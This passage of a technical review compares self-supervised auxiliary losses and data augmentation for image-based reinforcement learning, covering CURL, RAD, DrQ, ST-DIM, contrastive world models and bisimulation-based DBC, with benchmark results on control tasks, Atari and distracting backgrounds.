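Applying the contrastive loss to single frames instead of stacks of frames gave lower returns on every task except the reacher and the ball in a cup, so the features benefited from information about motion. When the contrastive loss alone trained the convolutional layers, the agent still learned most tasks nearly as well as possible, but it did much worse on the running cheetah.

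### Augmentation without the contrastive loss

Because the policy and the contrastive loss both use crops, CURL's scores can't show which of the two did the work. Srinivas and colleagues tried to separate them by giving SAC uncropped images and keeping the crops for the contrastive loss. After 500,000 steps, this agent improved on plain SAC by a factor of 2.0 on average, with a median of 1.7. The contrastive loss therefore helps by itself, but the full CURL averaged about four times plain SAC's return. (The agent without crops for SAC also used a smaller batch, which may explain part of the difference.)

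In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), Laskin, Lee and colleagues, including Srinivas and Abbeel, removed the contrastive loss. Their method, RAD, alters the images in each batch before training and leaves the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged. On the walking task, they tried six kinds of augmentation alone and in pairs, and random cropping by itself worked best by a wide margin.

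A crop both shifts the image and hides its edges. When these effects were tested separately, shifting the image gave the benefit and hiding the edges had little effect. In some cases, allowing shifts of up to two pixels was enough. The encoder's activity was concentrated on the walker's front knee without augmentation, but followed the outline of the whole body with crops or shifts.

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, traced the problem to overfitting. They trained SAC with encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million weights, and the larger encoders gave lower returns. Shifting each image at random by up to four pixels removed most of the difference. Their method, DrQ, also uses the fact that a small shift should not change the value of an action. It averages the critic's training target over K shifted copies of the next image:

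y = r + γ (1/K) Σ_k Q̄(f(o′, ν_k), a′_k)

Here f(o′, ν_k) is the next image o′ after a random shift ν_k, and a′_k is the action the actor chooses for that shifted copy. DrQ also averages the critic's loss over M shifted copies of the current image. The main experiments use two shifted copies of each image, current and next. With one copy of each, DrQ becomes a form of RAD.

The table gives the average return over the six control tasks, all with unchanged visuals.

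| Agent | Auxiliary loss | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC from pixels, no augmentation | None | 152 | 218 |
| SAC+AE | Reconstruction | 396 | 740 |
| CURL | Contrastive | 560 | 846 |
| DrQ | None | 688 | 882 |
| RAD | None | 717 | 898 |
| SAC from exact states | None | 774 | 902 |

RAD and DrQ did better than CURL at both points. Srinivas and colleagues accepted that augmentation alone probably works better when rewards are plentiful, because it optimizes the return directly, while the contrastive loss adds a second objective. They argued that CURL has the advantage when there is little or no reward, because its loss can still train an encoder. The six control tasks do not test this. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021), which presents a successor to DrQ, lists CURL among the methods in which augmentation had become an essential component.

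### Nineteen losses compared

RAD and DrQ have no auxiliary loss, but they also differ from CURL in their augmentation. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled comparison in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* They started from CURL's code and replaced only the auxiliary loss and the small network that computes it. Each agent trained SAC on images cropped from 100 to 84 pixels, then updated the encoder with its auxiliary loss. The baseline was the same agent without an auxiliary loss.

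They tested 19 approaches of four kinds:

- Six match two views of an image. CURL and two variants of it use false candidates, while BYOL, DINO and SimSiam only bring the two views together.
- Two identify a change to the input, such as the angle by which an image has been rotated or whether two frames are in the right order.
- Two reconstruct the image, either as SAC+AE does or after blanking half of its patches.
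- Nine predict some parts of a single step from others, for example the reward from the image and the action.

The agents trained on six control tasks for 100,000 environment steps, with ten random seeds per task. To limit the effect of unusual runs, Li and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the scores. They also calculated a relative score for each agent by measuring how many standard deviations it was above or below the average agent on each task, then adding up the six results.

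Eleven of the 19 approaches failed to beat the augmented baseline on the relative score. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent | Auxiliary loss | Average return | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no augmentation | None | 160 | −8.87 |
| SAC with crops (baseline) | None | 513 | 0.99 |
| SimSiam | Match two views, no false candidates | 44 | −12.54 |
| Predict-Future | Predict the next latent state | 275 | −6.20 |
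| SAC+AE | Reconstruct the image | 497 | 0.57 |
| CURL | Match two views, with false candidates | 524 | 1.13 |
| Predict-Reward | Predict the reward | 604 | 3.83 |
| DINO | Match two views, no false candidates | 638 | 3.96 |
| RAD | None | 666 | 5.31 |
| DrQ | None | 690 | 6.03 |

Cropping raised the average return by 353, and CURL's contrastive loss added only 11. Agents trained with SimSiam or the frame-order task did worse than SAC without augmentation. Collapse may explain SimSiam's failure, since it has neither false candidates nor a momentum encoder.

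Li and colleagues conclude that auxiliary losses bring no meaningful improvement over augmentation alone. This is fair for CURL and for the typical loss, but less clearly for the best ones. DINO and reward prediction beat the baseline by 125 and 91, though some of this may be luck, because the study tested 19 approaches and results differed widely between runs. RAD and DrQ outperformed all 19, but they used their own augmentation. When DrQ used the same crops as the other agents, its relative score fell to 3.90, about level with DINO.

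Small design choices also made a large difference. One approach predicted the next latent state, a vector of 50 numbers, and the reward, a single number. Averaging the error over all 51 numbers gave the reward almost no weight. When Li and colleagues weighted the two predictions equally, the return rose from 12 to 216 on the running cheetah and from 636 to 882 on the reacher.

They also trained some encoders before the policy, using 100,000 steps of data from another agent. With the reconstruction loss, this raised the average return from 497 to 672, but the agents with pretrained encoders had access to twice as much data. The baseline, which never used an auxiliary loss, reached 776 when it trained for 200,000 steps.

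In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues tried to recover the true state of the cartpole from each agent's features. Agents whose features recovered the state with less error tended to earn higher returns, with a correlation of −0.63 between error and return. Three other properties of the features, including how little they overlapped, correlated more weakly with return.

### Searching for the best mixture

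A mixture of losses might work better than a single loss, so Li and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search over the weights of six losses. They trained agents with many sets of weights, compared the agents' returns and moved the weights towards the better settings. The search could also adjust the strength of the augmentation by changing the size of the image before cropping.

They ran three versions on the control tasks. The first used only the running cheetah task, with 50 sets of weights over 15 generations and five seeds per set. It gave no weight to CURL's loss or to reconstruction, and relied mainly on BYOL and on predicting the next latent state and reward. The second ran for 45 generations on the same task with a wider range of weights. The third used all six tasks at once and relied mostly on predicting the action and reward from two successive images.

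The three mixtures had relative scores of 4.57, 4.90 and 5.50, higher than any of the 19 approaches. Only the third scored higher than RAD, by a small margin, and none scored as high as DrQ.

The choice of crop may explain some of the improvement. All three searches ended with images of 86 to 91 pixels before cropping, well below CURL's 100. On the cheetah, the first mixture scored 354.0, while SAC with crops from 88 pixels and no auxiliary loss scored 354.5. But over all six tasks, SAC with those lighter crops averaged 482, against 669 for the third mixture, so the losses probably helped on other tasks. An auxiliary loss and a better augmentation may provide some of the same benefit, which would explain why adding a loss helps less when the augmentation already suits the task.

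### Atari games and a robot arm

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven Atari games, with 400,000 environment steps and 20 seeds per game. Augmentation did not help on these games, where Efficient Rainbow had a relative score of 2.07 without it and −2.22 with it. CURL scored −0.52, and a mixture of losses found by searching on a single game scored −0.37.

Reconstruction did best, at 4.82, and was the only auxiliary loss to beat plain Efficient Rainbow. By contrast, Shelhamer and colleagues found that pretraining a reconstruction encoder for Atari hurt performance. Reconstruction's advantage here is uncertain, because it ranked first on only one of the seven games, Kangaroo, where its score was 1,155 with a standard deviation of 1,393.

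The last test used a real robot arm, which had to move its suction cup close to a cube as quickly as possible. Two fixed cameras supplied the images. After each episode the arm picked up the cube and dropped it somewhere new, so training could continue without human help. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps with ten seeds.

Without augmentation, the robot learned no useful policy. SAC with CURL's random crops and no auxiliary loss did best, ahead of CURL, the first searched mixture, and DrQ. DrQ had done best on the simulated control tasks, so the best augmentation also varied between settings.

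### Searching over what to predict

*Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) is more favourable to auxiliary losses. Li and colleagues had searched for weights for existing losses, whereas this project searched over the network's inputs and prediction targets. Each candidate loss covers a sequence of up to ten steps. Any observation, action or reward in the sequence can be an input, a target, both or neither. With ten possible error measures, this gives about 7.5 × 10²⁰ losses.

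A preliminary test narrowed the ten measures to squared error without false candidates. Its normalised score was 1.00, against 0.95 for CURL's contrastive measure, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs. The search then trained 100 agents at a time, each with a different loss, kept the best quarter and altered their losses to produce the next hundred. It ran on images from three control tasks, with a budget of 16,000 GPU hours per task. The researchers retested five leading candidates on all three tasks and chose this one:

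L = ‖h(g(o_{t+1}), a_{t+1}, a_{t+2}, a_{t+3}) − (r_t, r_{t+1}, ḡ(o_{t+2}), ḡ(o_{t+3}))‖²

Here g is the encoder, ḡ is its momentum encoder, and h is a small prediction network. The network takes one observation and three actions and predicts two rewards and the features of the next two observations.

With this loss, the average return on the six control tasks was 714 after 100,000 steps and 881 after 500,000, compared with 560 and 846 for CURL. Three of the tasks were not used in the search. The loss also raised the median score on 26 Atari games to 31.7% of human level, compared with 17.5% for CURL and 26.8% for DrQ.

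The auxiliary loss also worked for agents that received body measurements instead of images, beating the baselines on 12 of 18 tasks. RAD did much worse in this setting. Measurements can't be cropped, and the substitutes Laskin and colleagues had proposed, adding noise and rescaling the numbers, were less effective than the auxiliary loss.

### Why the two searches reached different conclusions

Different baselines explain much of the disagreement. The main results of *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* compare the winning loss with CURL, while Li and colleagues compared their mixtures with RAD and DrQ. The automated search paper also compares its winning loss with RAD on images, using CURL's settings for both, and finds no statistically significant difference.

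Both searches also show that a typical auxiliary loss does little good. In the first generation of the automated search, the average candidate did worse than SAC with crops on the cheetah and the walker. But on the cheetah, the top five candidates averaged 398 over training in the first generation and 498 in the last, compared with 286 for SAC with crops. The top-five averages are probably too high, because each candidate ran only once and choosing the best of many single runs favours lucky ones.

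Li and colleagues' prediction losses spanned one step, while those in the automated search could span several. Candidate losses with more observations among their targets than among their inputs scored higher by 80 on the cheetah and 74 on the walker, but only 2 on the reacher. The automated search also took its target features from a momentum encoder, after early experiments showed that the encoder could otherwise collapse.

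Tuning may have contributed too. In the final tests, the encoder's learning rate and the batch size for the winning loss varied by task. The CURL scores in the main comparison came from Srinivas and colleagues, who had not tuned CURL this way.

Other work leaves it unclear how much an auxiliary loss helps when augmentation is already good. MLR, which uses a loss that neither search included, clearly improved on augmented SAC early in training. But V-Simba, which has no auxiliary loss, did at least as well as more complex methods.

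### From learning speed to robustness

Li and colleagues used the same visuals to train and test their control and Atari agents, so a loss that didn't improve performance in those tests could still make a policy more robust.

CURL's loss gives little reason to expect robustness to new colours or backgrounds. It makes the features less sensitive only to what differs between the two crops, which is mainly their position. Both crops show the same colours and lighting, and most of the same background. If the background varies across the batch, features that encode it even make the matching crop easier to find.

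Laskin and colleagues also tested RAD on games with unseen levels, which differed from the training levels in layout as well as appearance. In BigFish, after training on 200 levels, random crops raised the score on unseen levels from 4.3 to 6.7, while random colour changes lowered it to 1.5. In Jumper, a navigation game, neither made much difference.

Laskin and colleagues tested the effect of visual change more directly with a modified version of the game CoinRun. They trained agents on 500 levels that used half of the available themes, which set the style of the backgrounds, floors, characters and obstacles, and tested them on 1,000 levels with the other themes. Three augmentations that alter colour improved the results more than random cropping did, although cropping had given the fastest learning on the walking task.

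Cropping is also a poor choice for some tasks, perhaps including the platform game in KAGE-Bench. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark for learning features from images, uses RAD with greyscale conversion and shuffled colour channels, which were the most useful augmentations for its puzzles in preliminary experiments.

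## Telling image patches apart

CURL's contrastive loss compares whole images, so it can fall close to zero once the features record any one detail that identifies the right image. Patch-level discrimination compares them separately at many positions, which encourages the encoder to record what is happening at each one. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018) presented a loss of this kind, Deep InfoMax, and reinforcement learning researchers adapted it to successive frames.

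Good evidence shows that matching patches helps an encoder record small objects, but the evidence that it makes the encoder ignore backgrounds is much weaker. Recording the background lowers the loss in many scenes. Whether it does depends on how the background behaves and which images serve as false matches.

### Why one feature can be enough

In the Atari game Boxing, two boxers move around a ring while a clock counts down the round. Suppose a network has to match each frame with the next one, choosing from 64 candidates. If the clock shows a different time in each candidate, an encoder that records only the clock can find every match. The loss falls from ln 64 ≈ 4.16, the level of random guessing, to nearly zero, and recording the boxers as well would hardly lower it further.

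Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) observed this failure in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They trained an encoder with a whole-image contrastive loss on successive frames, then tested whether a linear classifier could read the game's variables from the features. The F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.81 for the clock but only 0.13 for the player's horizontal position. With an encoder trained to predict the pixels of the next frame, the scores were 0.27 for the clock and 0.54 for the position. Pixel losses favour whatever fills many pixels, whereas this contrastive loss favoured whatever best distinguished the frames, however small.

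If the loss compares 16 patches separately and the clock lies in one of them, recording the clock removes the loss at that patch but leaves 15 × 4.16 = 62.4 of the original 66.5. To lower the rest, the encoder has to record what the other patches show, including the boxers. A patch of empty ring that looks the same in all 64 candidates doesn't affect what the encoder learns, because no feature could tell the candidates apart there. When Anand and colleagues added patches to their loss, the clock scored 0.92 and the player's position 0.56.

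### How ST-DIM matches patches

Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax (ST-DIM) takes local features from an intermediate layer of the convolutional encoder. This layer produces a grid of vectors, each computed from a region about one sixteenth the size of the frame. The final layer produces a latent state of 256 numbers for the whole frame.

ST-DIM adds up two losses. The global-to-local loss uses the latent state of one frame to pick out each patch of the next:

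L_GL = −Σ_{m,n} log [ exp(z_tᵀ W_g c_{m,n}(o_{t+1})) / Σ_{o*} exp(z_tᵀ W_g c_{m,n}(o*)) ]

z_t is the latent state of frame o_t, c_{m,n}(o) is the local vector at row m and column n of frame o, and W_g is a learned matrix. The inner sum runs over the true next frame and the other next frames in the batch, so the loss contrasts each patch with patches from the same position in other frames. At each position, this is the InfoNCE loss that CURL uses. The latent state has to summarise the whole grid to keep the loss low at every position.

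The local-to-local loss has the same form but replaces z_t with c_{m,n}(o_t), the local vector at the same position in the current frame. It trains the encoder's earlier layers to represent how each region changes from one frame to the next.

### What the features contain

Anand and colleagues used 22 Atari games to find out what information ST-DIM's features contain. A game keeps its variables in 128 bytes of memory, and the researchers used the source code to work out which bytes hold variables such as the ball's position and the score, labelling about 300 in all. They trained each encoder on frames from an agent that acted at random, then froze it and fitted a linear classifier for each variable on 35,000 frames.

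| What the classifier reads | Untrained encoder | Predicting pixels | Matching whole frames | ST-DIM | Encoder trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects, such as balls | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
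| Other variables | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Average over the games | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Matching whole frames did slightly worse on average than predicting pixels. Matching patches raised the score in every category, most of all for positions. ST-DIM still missed about half of the information about small objects that a perfect classifier would recover. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) tests a modified ST-DIM on a version of the benchmark that hides part of the game from the encoder. It reports about 66% accuracy for this method, compared with 38% for training on the labels.

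These scores measure what the features contain, and no agent learned to play from them. Anand and colleagues also examined the features of PPO agents trained on the games for 50 million frames. Those features averaged 0.27, below the 0.38 of an untrained encoder on the same frames. The Pong agent's features scored 0.09, yet it won by the maximum margin of 21 points, so a policy can evidently do well even when a linear classifier recovers little from its features.

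The benchmark also does little to test robustness to visual change. The games looked the same in training and testing, and much of the scenery never varies within a game, so that scenery could not help to tell frames apart.

### Which information control needs

ST-DIM predicts the next frame without taking the agent's action as input. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta et al., 2021) showed that leaving out the action can remove information the policy needs.

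Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Lowering an InfoNCE loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two things it matches. Rakelly and colleagues call an objective sufficient if, whenever its best features are the same for two states, every action also has the same optimal value Q in both. An agent can then learn the best policy from the features alone. They examined three objectives, where Z is the latent state and A the action:

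- Forward information, I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), is what the current features and the action together reveal about the next features. It is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state.
- State-only information, I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t), leaves out the action and is not sufficient.
- Inverse information, I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t), is what a change in the features reveals about the action behind it. It is not sufficient either, even with reward prediction added.

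The proof for forward information uses the fact that future rewards depend on future states. If the features and the action predict the next state as well as the true state would, they predict the return just as well. The result assumes that the data cover every state and that training finds the best possible features. It can fail when the reward depends on the action itself.

Rakelly and colleagues tested the theory on a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps from a random policy, froze it and trained SAC on its features, with five runs per experiment. The encoder trained with the inverse information objective represented the fruit poorly because the agent does not control the fruit, and the agent learned more slowly and received less reward.

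In another version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so under a random policy its current state doesn't help predict its next one. Features from the state-only objective predicted whether the gripper was open about as well as chance, so the agent could only move under the fruit and guess. Forward information worked in both versions.

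### Adding the action

*Deep Reinforcement and InfoMax Learning* (Mazoure, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2020) had already included the action. Its method, DRIML, combines the current frame's features with the action and matches them to the features of the frame k steps later. Each set of features can be local or global. DRIML trains the encoder jointly with C51, an algorithm that predicts the whole distribution of future returns instead of its average.

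The main test used 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with 50 million frames and three runs per game. On a scale where plain C51 scores 1.0, DRIML scored 1.48 with a fixed k and 1.9 when it adjusted k to how predictable the agent's own actions were. Without the action, DRIML scored 0.59, which fits the theory of Rakelly and colleagues. CURL scored 0.52. Plain C51 did best on three games.

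This result shows little about patches or robustness, because Mazoure and colleagues used only the global-to-global loss on Procgen and measured returns on the training levels. They did find that local-to-local matching helped on a few games, such as a space shooter with small objects on a dark background.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Local-guided Global*, used local structure without false matches. Their encoder processes each frame separately, and a further module estimates where each part of one frame has moved to in the next. It learns this by minimising

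L = Σ_p |I_a(p) − I_b(p + c(p))| + L_smooth

where I_a(p) is the brightness of frame a at position p, c(p) is the estimated displacement, and L_smooth penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring displacements. The method uses the displacements to shift the current features into a prediction of the next ones. A second network makes its own prediction from the features and the action. The loss compares both predictions with the actual next features.

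In tests with unchanged visuals, the method compared favourably with the best earlier methods on 13 of 26 Atari games and four of six control tasks. Its loss has no evident way to separate the body from a moving background, because pixels in a background video also have matching positions in the next frame.

### From reconstruction to mutual information

*Contrastive World Models*, by Bonnie Li, applies patch matching to Dreamer and tests it against moving backgrounds. Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts future latent states and rewards. It trains its actor and critic on sequences of latent states that the model predicts. Each latent state s_t includes a memory of earlier frames. The usual training objective has one term for reconstructing the image, one for predicting the reward, and one that keeps each predicted latent state close to the state computed with the next image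 as input.

The derivation starts from the reconstruction term, the average of ln p(o_t | s_t), which training tries to maximise. Subtracting ln p(o_t) changes nothing for the encoder, because the overall probability of an image does not depend on the latent state. The result is the mutual information between the image and the latent state:

E[ln p(o_t | s_t) − ln p(o_t)] = I(o_t; s_t)

The method therefore maximises mutual information directly and discards the decoder. To make the features useful for prediction, it replaces the current image with one h steps ahead and adds the actions a_{t:t+h} taken on the way, giving I([s_t, a_{t:t+h}]; o_{t+h}). This makes it a relative of Rakelly and colleagues' forward information. InfoNCE supplies a lower bound, which the method averages over an M by N grid of patches:

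J = (1/MN) Σ_{m,n} ln [ exp([s_t, a_{t:t+h}]ᵀ W e_{m,n}(o_{t+h})) / Σ_b exp([s_t, a_{t:t+h}]ᵀ W e_{m,n}(o_b)) ]

e_{m,n}(o) is the local vector for one patch, and o_b ranges over the candidate images in the batch. Training maximises J, so the formula has no minus sign. It corresponds to ST-DIM's global-to-local loss with actions and a longer horizon. The reward and transition terms remain.

The derivation does not show that the new objective will ignore backgrounds. The equality holds for the true probability p(o_t | s_t), which a real decoder only approximates. *MInCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reconstruction with an imperfect decoder maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between image and latent state, and shows that a contrastive loss between the two does the same. Information about the background counts towards this mutual information just as information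 about the body does.

Before they reach the maximum, reconstruction rewards accuracy at every pixel, while InfoNCE rewards only what helps to tell the candidates apart. The InfoNCE bound cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is ln 50 ≈ 3.9 for 50 candidates, so finer detail brings no further gain once the features identify the right patch.

### Results with moving backgrounds

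The experiments compare the patch-matching agent with Dreamer and with a baseline that predicts the features of a future image. The baseline gets its target features from a momentum encoder, and its loss uses no false matches. All three agents use the same method to learn how to act. They trained for a million steps on three control tasks (spinning a finger, running as a cheetah and walking), with three runs per task.

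The agents' final returns differed clearly only when the background moved. With coloured balls bouncing in the background, the patch-matching agent matched or beat Dreamer on two of the three tasks. Its clearest advantage was on the cheetah, where Dreamer levelled off at a much lower return. The momentum baseline made almost no progress on any task. With colour videos of natural footage from the Kinetics collection, the patch-matching agent clearly beat both other agents on all three tasks. It also trained faster because it has no decoder.

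The abstract claims a substantial advantage over both rivals when distractors are simple, but the paper's agent beat or tied Dreamer on only two of three tasks. The results appear only as learning curves averaged over three runs, so small differences mean little. *Contrastive World Models* acknowledges the small scale and the use of an older Dreamer architecture. The experiment includes no agent that matches whole images, so it can't show how much the patches contributed. This matters because Dreamer's developers tried a contrastive version in 2020, and it did worse than reconstruction on most tasks.

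Bonnie Li suggests that the momentum baseline failed because it had no patch-level objective and could meet its target by encoding the motion of the distractors. The failure may be specific to that baseline. MInCo, a Dreamer-based agent by Sun and colleagues, matches two randomly shifted copies of the same whole image and copes with distracting backgrounds, although it also uses neither patches nor false matches. With video backgrounds, its return was 736 on the running cheetah and 803 on cartpole swing-up, not far below the 825 and 857 it reached on plain backgrounds. Gradually increasing the weight of its transition term and learning to infer the action from successive images also contributed to these results.

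### Where the false matches come from

Suppose each episode has its own background, and the network has to pick the true next frame out of four. If the three false frames come from other episodes, features that record only the background are enough to identify the true one, so the loss can approach zero. If the false frames come from the same episode, all four share a background, and those features leave the loss at ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Only features that change during the episode, such as the body's pose, can then lower it.

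Splitting the image into patches doesn't solve this problem. The clock in Boxing lies in one patch, so it can lower the loss only there, but a background appears in nearly every patch and can lower the loss in all of those. The table applies the same reasoning to other backgrounds.

| Background | Does recording it help with false matches from other episodes? | And with false matches from the same episode? |
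|---|---|---|
| The same in every episode | No | No |
| Fixed within an episode, different between episodes | Yes | No |
| Moving predictably | Yes | Yes |
| Redrawn at random at every step | No | No |

Anand and colleagues produced an extreme case by taking ST-DIM's false matches from a different game. The average score in their feature tests fell from 0.68 to 0.26, well below that of an untrained encoder. Any feature that revealed which game was on the screen would have been enough to find the match. (This version also removed the comparison over time, which may explain part of the drop.)

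In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes through a maze. The walls differ between episodes but stay fixed within each one. When the false matches came from other episodes, the network identified matches with close to 100% accuracy, but its features mostly recorded the wall layout. Frames from the same maze formed a tight cluster, and distances between features were a poor measure of progress through the puzzle.

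Their remedy is to draw several pairs from each episode in the batch, so that some false matches share the true match's walls. In the ideal version, where all false matches share them, the loss gives a lower bound on

I(X; X₊ | C) = I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C)

where X is a state, X₊ a later state from the same episode, and C everything that stays fixed during the episode. The equation holds when X already reveals C, as a Sokoban board reveals its walls. The subtracted term removes the reward for recording what is fixed. In practice, two pairs per episode were enough to improve planning, most of all in Sokoban and a number-jumping puzzle. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports the same failure in two contrastive architectures that learned from simulated and experimental recordings, and uses the same remedy.

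The fixed-background problem also affects losses without false matches. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) used images of a moving dot over background noise to test networks that predict their own features. The networks located the dot at least as well as a reconstruction network when the noise changed at every step, but failed when it stayed fixed. *Predictive Closure* (2026) argues that the encoder leaves out a randomly changing background because it can't be predicted, whereas a fixed one is trivial to predict. The paper also describes an experiment in which even a small fixed pattern took up most of the latent state.

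A background that moves predictably is harder to remove, because encoding it still helps lower the loss even when false matches are drawn from the same episode. *H-JEPA* (2026) notes that its analysis cannot distinguish a moving clock or fan from a fixed background. Mazoure and colleagues found that keeping predictable objects was useful in a version of Ms. Pac-Man where only one of the four ghosts was dangerous, and the dangerous one changed every 5,000 episodes. DRIML adapted to each change faster than plain C51, which the researchers attribute to DRIML's features also encoding the harmless ghosts.

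Rakelly and colleagues tested both kinds of changing background in their fruit-catching game. Forward information gave useful features both when ten coloured circles appeared in new places at every step and when the circles bounced around the screen. The researchers warn that with a more complex moving background and a network of limited size, the encoder might record the background instead of the fruit.

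*Contrastive World Models* doesn't specify which episodes its false matches came from. The patch formula sums over the batch, which suggests images from other sequences and probably other episodes, but an earlier formula in the derivation sums over time steps. This hardly matters for bouncing balls, because recording their motion would lower the loss either way. It matters more for videos, because the general look of the footage would help rule out images from other episodes, but only changes within the footage would help rule out images from the same episode.

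The agent's success with videos is therefore no evidence that its features left the background out. The features may have recorded both the background and the pose, with the reward term and the patches that showed the body keeping the pose from being crowded out. A decoder trained on the finished features could test this. Sun and colleagues trained one for MInCo, and the reconstructed images followed the body's movements but largely omitted the video. *Contrastive World Models* includes no such test. Its agents also trained with the distractors present, so the paper does not show how they would cope with unseen visuals.

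Taking false matches from the same episode has two drawbacks. Sun and colleagues point out that early in training a cheetah may stay in one posture for several steps, so a supposedly false match can show the same state as the true one. Also, if all the false matches come from the same episode, the contrastive loss doesn't train the encoder to record anything that stays fixed throughout it, even if the task depends on it. In the reacher task, for example, an arm has to touch a target that doesn't move during the episode, so the encoder would have to learn the target's position from the reward-based losses.

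## Predicting reward and the next state instead of pixels

A policy needs features that determine the next reward and features that influence later rewards. In a walking task, for example, the reward may depend only on speed, but the joint angles also matter because they determine the speed a moment later. An auxiliary loss can target this information by training the encoder to predict the reward and its own next latent state. A background video affects neither the reward nor the body, so the encoder can leave it out without making either prediction worse, whereas leaving it out always raises the error under a reconstruction loss.

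When distractors move, agents that predict reward and the next state have mostly done better than agents that reconstruct pixels. Adding a loss that makes distances between latent states match a theoretical ideal has improved results little. It is also uncertain how much of the background the encoder drops, because these losses rarely penalise keeping it.

### When two states count as the same

Bisimulation treats two states as the same when they give equal rewards and lead to equivalent next states under every action. It sorts states into groups. Two states s_i and s_j can share a group only if, for every action a and every group G,

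R(s_i, a) = R(s_j, a) and P(G | s_i, a) = P(G | s_j, a)

Here R is the reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to a state in group G. Two images of a walker in the same pose meet both conditions even if their background videos differ.

Many groupings satisfy this definition, including one that gives every state its own group and so discards no information. The useful grouping is the coarsest, which merges every pair of states the definition allows. An agent that observes only the current group can still find the best policy.

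Exact groups are impractical when rewards and positions vary continuously, since a reward difference of 0.001 separates two states as completely as a difference of 1. In 2004, Ferns and colleagues proposed a bisimulation metric, which measures how far apart two states are:

d(s_i, s_j) = max_a [ |R(s_i, a) − R(s_j, a)| + γ W(P(· | s_i, a), P(· | s_j, a)) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The distance between states is measured by d, so d appears on both sides of the equation.

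Suppose states A and B each lead back to themselves whatever the agent does, and A gives 0.5 more reward per step. With a discount of γ = 0.9, the distance d between them must satisfy d = 0.5 + 0.9d, so d = 5. This is also the difference in their total discounted reward. If two earlier states have equal rewards but one leads to A and the other to B, they are 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 apart, so the metric also separates states whose rewards differ only later.

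Two renderings of the same state give the same reward, and taking any given action in both leads to two renderings of the same next state. If D is the largest distance between any such pair, then D is at most 0 (the difference in reward) + 0.9D (the contribution from the next states), so D must be 0. An encoder whose distances matched this metric exactly would give both images the same latent state.

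### How DBC trains the encoder

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the metric into an auxiliary loss. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), avoids the search over all actions by using only the action that the agent took. It minimises

L_DBC = (‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂_i, P̂_j))²

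where ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two latent states, and P̂_i is a predicted distribution over the next latent state, given z_i and the action. The prediction is a Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean and a spread for the features, because the Wasserstein distance W₂ between two Gaussians has a simple formula.

Suppose two steps have rewards that differ by 0.5 and predicted next latent states that are 2 apart, with equal spreads. The target distance is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. If the encoder places the two images 3 apart, the loss is (3 − 2.3)² = 0.49, and the gradient moves their encodings closer together.

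Each round of training works as follows:

1. The agent acts and stores the step.
2. It draws a batch of stored steps and pairs each one with another from a shuffled copy of the batch.
3. SAC updates the actor and critic, and the critic's loss also updates the encoder.
4. The distance loss updates the encoder.
5. A prediction loss updates the encoder and the network that predicts the next latent state.

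Zhang and colleagues found that adding everything into a single loss made training less stable.

SLAC, an agent that reconstructs images, generally did best when the visuals were unchanged. When coloured circles drifted across the background, DBC's returns held steady while the other agents' returns began to fall. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than all of them. The agents in these comparisons trained with the distractors present. DBC was also trained with circles and then tested with videos it had not seen, and the researchers report that it still ignored the background.

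They also built a highway driving task in the CARLA simulator, with 20 other vehicles and five cameras on the car's roof. After 100,000 training steps, DBC drove 179 metres on average before the episode ended, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, an earlier method that predicts the reward and the next latent state. But DeepMDP's crashes were milder than DBC's, and each method had only three runs.

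### The same predictions without the distance

DBC already predicts its next latent state, so its success does not show that the distance loss is necessary. Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, tested a simpler SAC agent whose auxiliary loss contains only the two predictions:

L_aux = ‖z′ − P̂(z, a)‖² + (r − R̂(P̂(z, a)))²

Here z′ is the next latent state, P̂ predicts z′ from the current latent state and the action, and R̂ predicts the reward from P̂'s output. The two terms have equal weight. The agent uses no augmentation, decoder or contrastive loss.

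The main tests used six control tasks with driving videos in the background and five runs per agent. Training and testing drew on the same collection of videos, so the results measure how well an agent learns amid distractors more than how well it handles new ones. The simple agent did only slightly worse with videos than with plain backgrounds, and it outperformed plain SAC in both settings.

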